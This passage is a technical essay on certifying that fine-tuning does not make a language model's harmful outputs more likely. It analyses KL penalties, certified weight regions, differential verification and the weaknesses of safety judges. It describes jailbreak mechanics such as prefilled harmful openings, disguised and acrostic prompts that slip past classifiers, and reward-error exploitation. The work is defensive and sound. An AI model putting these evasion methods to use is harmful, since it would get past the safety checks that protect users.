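Training software estimates the divergence by drawing answers from M1 and comparing their log-probabilities under the two models. An answer that M1 gives one time in a million almost never appears in these samples, so the estimate rarely reflects a change in its probability.

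### What perfect training would guarantee

Let r(y) be the reward for output y and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β·KL(M1‖M0). The best possible distribution is

M\*(y) = M0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of M0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. To see why, substitute M\* into the objective, which then becomes β·ln Z − β·KL(M1‖M\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the maximum is at M1 = M\*.

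Jensen's inequality says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. If r̄ is the mean reward of the base model's answers, Z is therefore at least exp(r̄/β), and

M\*(y)/M0(y) ≤ exp((r(y) − r̄)/β)

An output can gain probability only if its reward is above r̄. If every disallowed output for a prompt has a reward at or below r̄, the stringwise comparison holds for that prompt, regardless of answer length.

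The mean r̄ differs between prompts, and a jailbreak can lower it. Suppose a jailbroken base model nearly always complies, and β = 1:

| Output | Reward | Base model (M0) | Ideal tuned model (M\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful answer | −2 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Mildly harmful answer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The mean reward is −0.9, so the mildly harmful answer has an above-average reward and its probability rises. The total probability of harmful answers still falls, from 0.90 to 0.63. To guarantee that this total does not rise, it is enough that every harmless answer has at least as high a reward as every harmful one.

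If rewards are finite, the formula never reduces a probability to zero. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) assumes that harmful texts learned in pretraining likewise keep a nonzero probability after safety training, and proves from this and other assumptions that jailbreaks cannot be prevented.

### Why a trained network does not inherit the guarantee

The inequality holds for the rewards used in training, which can differ from the ones the developer intended because the reward model makes mistakes. A small β magnifies these mistakes. With β = 0.1, a harmful answer that scores one point above the mean can become up to 22,000 times as likely.

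Training also stops short of the optimum. If the final objective is g below its maximum, the formula above gives KL(M1‖M\*) = g/β, but g is unknown because nobody can calculate Z for a real model. DPO is derived from the same ideal solution, yet in refusal experiments, Razin and colleagues found that it moved probability to answers that were in neither half of a training pair. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

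### How much harm a small divergence allows

A developer might hope to skip the reward model and rely on a measured KL divergence. Let q = M0(D) and p = M1(D). Grouping all outputs into "harmful" and "harmless" cannot increase the divergence, so

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(M1‖M0)

For a base model that gives a harmful answer once in a million times, the largest p that satisfies this is:

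| KL budget for the whole answer | Highest possible harmful probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.012 |
| 1 nat | 0.095 |
| 10 nats | 0.76 |

The last row can be checked by substituting p = 0.76 into the left side. The first term is then 0.76 × ln(760,000) ≈ 10.29 and the second is about −0.34, for a total of 9.95. A tuned model can reach these limits by scaling the probabilities of all harmful answers up by one factor and those of all harmless answers down by another. Ruling out even a doubling of the harmful probability would require a budget below 0.0000004 nats.

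*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports mean divergences from the base model of 1.35 and 2.44 nats after two kinds of fine-tuning, measured at the first generated token alone. If training were limited to a divergence of 1.35 nats, an event's probability could still rise from one in a million to one in eight.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a million points to answers whose total probability is one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds 10 points to the average reward but less than 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence. The researchers tested two reward models, and both appeared to have light tails. A bounded reward prevents this failure.

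Their experiments also show where the penalty works well. They searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards and found strings that Llama 2 would almost never write. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A fluent harmful answer requires much less divergence because the base model is already far more likely to produce its wording.

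Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested a hard cap on divergence from the base model instead of a penalty. They trained Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The network's design kept the total divergence within 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. The trained teachers often gave empty replies, because these led to empty student replies, which counted as neutral rather than negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat version's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version's in 88.7%.

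Switching to silence used most of the trained model's divergence budget, and staying silent afterwards added little. Harmful compliance could work the same way. If the base model opens with "Sure, here is how" once in 10,000 times and then always continues harmfully, making that opening certain adds 9.2 nats of divergence. Averaged over 500 tokens, that is only 0.018 nats per token, which looks negligible on a training chart. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the total divergence rather than the average per token.

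Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also find KL too weak to prevent overfitting to reward errors. They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio M1/M0 over M1's answers, whereas KL averages its logarithm. If the average ratio is at most C, then M1(D)² ≤ C·M0(D). With C = 100 and M0's harmful probability at one in a million, M1's cannot exceed 0.01, whereas a KL budget of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, allows 0.38. But their method penalises the divergence without enforcing a limit on it, and their theorem concerns how much preference data is needed to reach a high reward.

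### Constraining what happens to safety examples

Another approach protects a list of prompts paired with safe answers. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) allows fine-tuning to lower the log-probability of the safe answer by more than τ on at most a share α of the examples. With the paper's settings, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at least 95% of the safe answers must keep at least 90% of their original probability.

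At each step, their algorithm checks whether the planned weight change would move the model too quickly towards breaking the constraint. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. They tested it on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using task data that was half harmful, and report better results than earlier defences. However, the proof that training never leaves the permitted region requires exact gradients, and real training estimates them from small batches.

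Even if the constraint held exactly, it would not limit harmful outputs. One particular refusal might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ because there are so many ways to word it, and keeping 90% of that puts almost no limit on the rest of the distribution. Protection may not extend to new prompts either. In a Llama-7B experiment in *Every Sample Counts* (2026), constraining the loss on individual training examples changed the training losses but left the test losses almost identical.

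A developer can instead limit how far the weights move. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the weights stay within a distance ε of the aligned model, the average loss on safety data rises by at most L·ε, where L limits how steeply the loss can change near the aligned model. The theorem assumes that such an L exists and gives no way to calculate it for a large network. In tests on Llama-2-7B, keeping the weights close preserved the original behaviour but limited what the model could learn.

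### Certified regions of weight space

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a safe region instead of assuming a value for L. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region T of weight space that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

The average is over inputs x and correct labels y, φ measures how badly the model does, and δ is the worst acceptable score. Any update that stays in T is safe, whatever data or training algorithm produced it. For a comparison with the base model M0, δ would be M0's score plus a margin. Without a margin, T would exclude every update that made the score even slightly worse.

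The simplest region is a box, which gives each weight its own interval. Suppose a hate-speech classifier has weights 1.0 and 0.5 and flags a text if the weighted sum of its features is positive. Training may move each weight by up to 0.1. A text with features (2, 1) scores 2.5, and any permitted update keeps that score between 2.2 and 2.8, so the text stays flagged. A text with features (1, −1.8) scores 0.1, but its score can range from −0.18 to 0.38, so an update might stop it from being flagged. Only the first text counts as correct under the certificate.

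For deeper networks, interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer, which takes up to four times as much computation as running the network normally. The ranges are sound but can be much too wide, because the method ignores how values depend on each other. Zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides, can represent weights that move together.

The method then proceeds as follows:

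1. Start with a small box around the current weights.
2. Widen the intervals by gradient steps, with a penalty if the worst-case score exceeds δ. Adjust the strength of the penalty at the same time. This is the "primal-dual" search.
3. Save several boxes along the way, since the largest is not always the most useful, and calculate a final certificate for each.
4. During fine-tuning, move any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end. If the interval is 0.9 to 1.1 and training proposes 1.4, the weight becomes 1.1.

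The search needs a smooth score, so it uses the probability of the correct label. The final certificate uses actual accuracy.

A finite set of examples gives only an estimate of the average, so the threshold needs a correction. For scores between 0 and 1 and N independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality lowers the threshold by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where β is now the accepted chance of error. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 0.012, so a certified accuracy of 90% on the sample becomes 88.8% on the whole population. The examples must be separate from those used to find the box. A correction of this size is tolerable for accuracy, but reducing it to one in a million would take 1.5 trillion examples.

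### What the fine-tuning experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. The models included OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the 80-million-parameter M2-BERT, and all five stayed frozen. The researchers trained one linear layer on top to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset, certified a box for that layer, and then fine-tuned the layer on five other hate-speech datasets.

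The box guaranteed a minimum accuracy on Jigsaw after any permitted update. The paper plots these minimums without listing their values, and describes them as non-trivial but conservative. Accuracy on the new datasets was sometimes slightly lower than that of a conventionally fine-tuned M2-BERT, and sometimes equal or higher. A test on sentiment analysis in eight languages gave similar results.

The drawback was clearer in a test with handwritten digits and a small image network. After certification on the first pair of digits, an ordinary box allowed only 20% accuracy on the next task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights, using sample data from the next task to decide which to leave free. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds without it.

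All these certificates concern the accuracy of a classifier with a few possible labels, whereas a guarantee about harmful outputs would have to cover the probabilities of long texts. Suppose fine-tuning may change only a language model's last layer, which multiplies a vector h by a matrix to get a score for each token. If each weight changes by at most ε, each score changes by at most ε·Σ|hᵢ|, and each token's log-probability by at most twice that. If h has 4,096 entries and normalisation keeps Σ|hᵢ| at or below 4,096, limiting the change in each token's probability to about 1% requires ε to be about 0.0000012. For a weight of 0.02, that is a hundredth of the rounding step in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format.

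This bound would hold for every prompt, including jailbreaks. But changes of 1% per token still compound over a long answer, and the permitted updates would be too small to teach the model anything. Including earlier layers makes the ranges even wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of deep networks may be effectively frozen as a result.

### Differentially private fine-tuning

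Differentially private training applies the e^ε limit described earlier to each training example, usually by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. Removing k examples then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(kε). This includes the probability of a harmful output, if it is taken over the randomness in both the training run and the answer.

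Suppose ε = 1 and someone adds ten harmful examples to the training data. If a model trained without them would give harmful answers once in a million times, the guarantee limits the rate with them to about 2%. This limit is relative to another fine-tuned model, not to M0. A comparison with M0 would require removing the whole dataset, and for 1,000 examples the factor is e^1000. Differential privacy therefore offers some protection against a few poisoned examples, but none against the general loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found after training on harmless data.

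### Verifying two networks together

A fine-tuned network usually has weights close to those of its base, so a verifier can get tighter bounds by analysing the difference between the two networks directly. Suppose one network computes 1.00·x and the other 1.01·x, for x between −10 and 10. Analysing them separately gives output ranges of −10 to 10 and −10.1 to 10.1, which allow a difference of up to 20.1. Direct analysis gives a difference of 0.01·x, which is never more than 0.1. It also gives exactly zero for two identical networks, whereas separate analysis could not certify even an exact copy.

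*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool that compares two networks by passing a set of inputs through both, layer by layer. It uses one zonotope (a type of geometric set) to bound the possible values in each network and a third to bound the difference between them. For proving that the networks' numerical outputs stay within a tolerance of each other, the median speed-up was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools. Tracking differences did not help to prove that both networks always choose the same label, because even a tiny difference can change the label when two labels score almost equally. Both problems are coNP-complete for networks built from linear layers and the max(0, x) function, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

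Later work relaxes the requirement that every input pass. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a chosen share of inputs. Their definition covers fine-tuned networks, but they designed the tool for compressed ones and tested it on image classifiers and ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The bounds can be loose. In one worked example, the method guarantees similarity on 23.6% of inputs, which is more than the 13.9% from Hoeffding's inequality but far less than the 77.8% from direct calculation with the same linear bounds.

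Related 2026 work addresses different comparisons. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two runs of a single small network on similar inputs, and call such verification much underexplored. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) covers large models, but it checks whether two software implementations of the same model are equivalent, not whether two sets of weights behave alike.

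No published tool appears to bound the difference in the probability of harmful outputs between a large language model and its fine-tuned version by analysing their weights together. Such a tool would need tight bounds for attention and softmax over dozens of layers. It would also have to account for each sampled token becoming part of the next input, and then sum the differences over all the outputs in D.

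## Which risks does a valid certificate leave uncovered?

A valid certificate that M1(D) ≤ M0(D) applies only to one oracle, one group of prompts, one choice of decoding settings and one pair of models. If any of these differs in real use, fine-tuning may have made harmful answers more likely even though the certificate is correct.

### Harm that the oracle misses

D contains the outputs that the oracle flags. Let T contain the outputs that are truly harmful. The tuned model's true harm is at most M1(D) plus the probability of the harmful outputs that the oracle misses. The base model's true harm is at least M0(D) minus the probability of its false alarms. Subtracting gives

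M1(T) − M0(T) ≤ M1(D) − M0(D) + (missed harm in M1) + (false alarms in M0)

Suppose the total probability of flagged outputs falls from 0.010 to 0.008 after fine-tuning. If the oracle misses harmful outputs with a total probability of 0.003 in the tuned model, and false alarms make up 0.001 of the base model's total, the true probability of harm may have risen by up to 0.002. False alarms don't affect the stringwise comparison, but it still doesn't cover missed harmful outputs because they are outside D. A ratio bound on all outputs avoids both problems.

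The formula is simpler if the oracle has the same error rates on both models. Suppose it flags a share t of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones. The flagged rate is then t·M(T) + f·(1 − M(T)), so a margin of δ on flagged rates allows the true harm rate to rise by up to δ/(t − f).

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, measured both shares for seven safety classifiers. They used 35,508 answers that four chat models gave to risky Chinese prompts disguised in 21 ways, such as role play, encoding and translation. The last column is calculated from their results for four of the classifiers:

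| Classifier | Harmful answers flagged (t) | Safe answers flagged (f) | Margin on true harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 2.0 × δ |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 2.9 × δ |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 5.0 × δ |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | None |

PolyGuard flagged safe answers more often than harmful ones, so on these prompts a falling flagged rate would indicate rising harm. All seven classifiers missed most of the harmful answers to two kinds of acrostic prompt, which spread a message across the beginnings of lines.

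These prompts were designed to be hard. Most classifiers disagreed with the reference labels far less often on the undisguised versions. Other language models produced most of the labels, and experts checked samples. The labels follow a strict policy under which a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking is unsafe, so some of the apparent misses are disagreements about policy.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests, most of them produced by jailbreak attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Another judge had already flagged every answer, so the results describe difficult cases and don't give an overall miss rate. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them agreed and were wrong.

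A developer can correct for the judge's known error rates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a small set of human labels to estimate t, the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and f, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. They then apply the judge to a much larger set. The developer can certify a harmful rate below α only if the flagged rate is below f + (t − f)·α, minus an allowance for the uncertainty in the estimates.

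When harm is rare, that allowance makes the test hard to pass. Suppose t is 0.9, f is 0.05 and α is 1%, which gives a threshold of 0.0585 before the allowance. A model that never answers harmfully still has a flagged rate of about 0.05. For it to pass even half the time, people must label about 1,750 harmless answers. If α is 1 in 10,000, they must label about 18 million. Having people check only the answers that the judge flags is much less work. This removes the false alarms, and the true rate is then the confirmed rate divided by t. In the earlier test with 124,000 answers per model, people would have to check about 6,200 false alarms per model.

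### When the oracle errs differently on the two models

Fine-tuning often changes how a model writes, and style affects how automated judges label its answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers as stories. Human annotators gave the stories the same labels as the originals. But the HarmBench judge, a widely used classifier, missed 36% of the harmful answers, up from 12%, while its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers than before. These percentages are rough because the test used only 50 harmful and 50 safe answers.

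Suppose the base model answers harmfully 10% of the time in its usual style. With these error rates, the HarmBench judge flags 28.6% of its answers. If fine-tuning teaches the model to write stories and raises its harmful rate to 25%, the share of answers flagged falls to 26.5%.

A judge that is equally accurate on both models can still make one look more harmful than the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*: two systems both answer harmfully half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Its mistakes are mostly misses on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, so it flags 46% of the first system's answers and 60% of the second's. The researchers recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system.

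Correcting both models with the same estimates of t and f can increase the error. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge's t − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler shows that when t − f differs between models, a shared correction can give a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Safety judges could fail in the same way.

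Some judges are much harder to sway than others. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Style Over Substance* that adding framing text around an unchanged harmful answer reversed up to 19.9% of one judge's correct verdicts, but at most 1.2% of the most robust judge's.

### Other decoding settings

Earlier, a comparison at temperature 1 gave the opposite result at temperature 0. The same reversal can happen between two settings that both sample at random. Suppose a prompt has three possible one-token answers:

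| Answer | Base model (M0) | Tuned model (M1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Safe answer A | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Safe answer B | 0 | 0.32 |

To change the temperature, the software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, it squares each probability. The base model's harmful probability becomes 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31, and the tuned model's becomes 0.1225/0.3338, or about 0.37.

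| Temperature | Harmful probability, M0 | Harmful probability, M1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.359 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lower temperatures favour the single most likely answer. The tuned model is more likely to answer safely overall, but it splits that probability between two safe answers, so each is less likely than the harmful one. Fine-tuning that teaches a model more varied ways to refuse could have this effect.

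A developer who offers several temperature settings needs a certificate for each, because no rule identifies a "worst" temperature whose certificate would cover the others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different verdicts in different runs. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, possibly because the answers were less coherent.

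### Answers that begin partway through

A certificate normally covers answers the model writes from the first token. It may not cover answers whose opening words the caller supplies, which some services allow, or interrupted answers that software asks the model to continue.

This matters because safety training mostly affects how answers begin, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared raw and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions and found that the two versions' next-token probabilities differed far more in the first few tokens than later on. Llama's chat version began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Starting the raw Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

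When Qi and colleagues started a safety-trained model's answer with the first tokens of a harmful one, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. They explain that human-written training examples rarely begin harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has little chance to penalise what follows. Adding examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made the models more robust. The models tested are older, and newer ones may have safety training that affects more than the first few tokens.

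For any opening u, the probability of harm after it is at most M(D)/M(u). If M(D) is at most 0.001 and M(u) is one in a million, this gives an upper limit of 1,000, which is no restriction because a probability is never more than 1.

A certificate that compares the tuned model with the base model can also miss harm that appears when a caller supplies the start of the answer. Suppose the base model writes a certain opening once in 10,000 answers and then continues with a particular harmful text 20% of the time. The tuned model writes the opening once in 100,000 answers but continues with the harmful text 90% of the time. The probability of the complete harmful output has fallen from 0.00002 to 0.000009, so even the stringwise comparison holds. But if a caller supplies the opening, the probability of the harmful text has risen from 20% to 90%. To cover this case, the developer has to treat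 the supplied opening as part of the prompt and certify it separately.

### Many answers instead of one

If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n independent ones is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Harmful probability per answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers | 1 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

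A small allowed increase in the probability of harmful answers can still produce many of them when a model is heavily used. If the base model never answers harmfully and the certificate allows that probability to rise by 1 in 10,000, a service that gives ten million answers a day could produce 1,000 harmful ones daily.

If a certificate shows, with no margin, that the tuned model is no more likely than the base model to answer a particular prompt harmfully, then the tuned model is also no more likely to give a harmful answer at least once when that prompt is repeated any number of times. A comparison of averages across prompts doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the base model always answers one prompt in 100 harmfully and never the other 99, while the tuned model answers every prompt harmfully 1% of the time. Both averages are 1%, but if someone asks each prompt 100 times, the base model will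 answer one prompt harmfully at least once, and the tuned model about 63.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect in two Llama 2 chat models. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 decoding settings. The share of answers that were harmful stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more prompts had a small chance of producing one instead of almost none.

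### Prompts that nobody tested

A certificate for a list of prompts covers only that list, and one for a distribution of prompts allows some exceptions. The tests by Yang and colleagues show how much wording can matter. The four chat models gave harmful answers to between 0.9% and 3.4% of the plain prompts, and to between 11.7% and 30.1% of the disguised ones. The two sets contain different mixtures of questions and statements, so the disguises may not explain the whole difference.

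In theory, a model can also contain rare triggers that no efficient test finds. Su and colleagues prove that jailbreaks cannot be prevented, but their proof does not imply that testers would fail to find them.

### Later changes to the weights

A certificate for one set of weights no longer applies after any further training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. Merging the model with another or rounding its weights to save memory also requires a new certificate. A certificate that covers a region of weight space still holds for updates that stay inside that region. A guarantee that depends on a sampling wrapper ends when someone removes the wrapper.

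### What a certificate should state

With so many gaps, a certificate might seem pointless. But much of the damage that researchers have measured would have been visible on ordinary prompts with standard settings. For example, the Llama-2 chat model that became less safe after training on everyday Alpaca instructions could not have earned a certificate with a margin of one percentage point on the same benchmark. A narrow guarantee is worth having if its users can tell what it covers, so a certificate should state:

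- **Models:** hashes of both sets of weights, and any filter or sampling wrapper on which the result depends.
- **Comparison:** whether it is stringwise, total, additive or a ratio bound, the value of δ or C, and the base model's own harmful probability.
- **Prompts:** the exact list or distribution, the standing instructions, and whether the result holds for each prompt or on average. It should also say whether callers may supply the start of an answer.
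- **Generation:** the temperature, any excluded tokens, the length cap, and the software and number format.
- **Oracle:** its version and grading instructions, and how it treats disputed or unreadable verdicts. Its rates of missed harm and false alarms should appear separately for each model and category of harm, with the source of the reference labels.
- **Evidence:** whether the result is a sound bound or a statistical one. A statistical result also needs its confidence level, sample size and stopping rule.
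- **Use:** the number of answers expected in deployment, the resulting number of harmful ones, and the changes that would require a new certificate.
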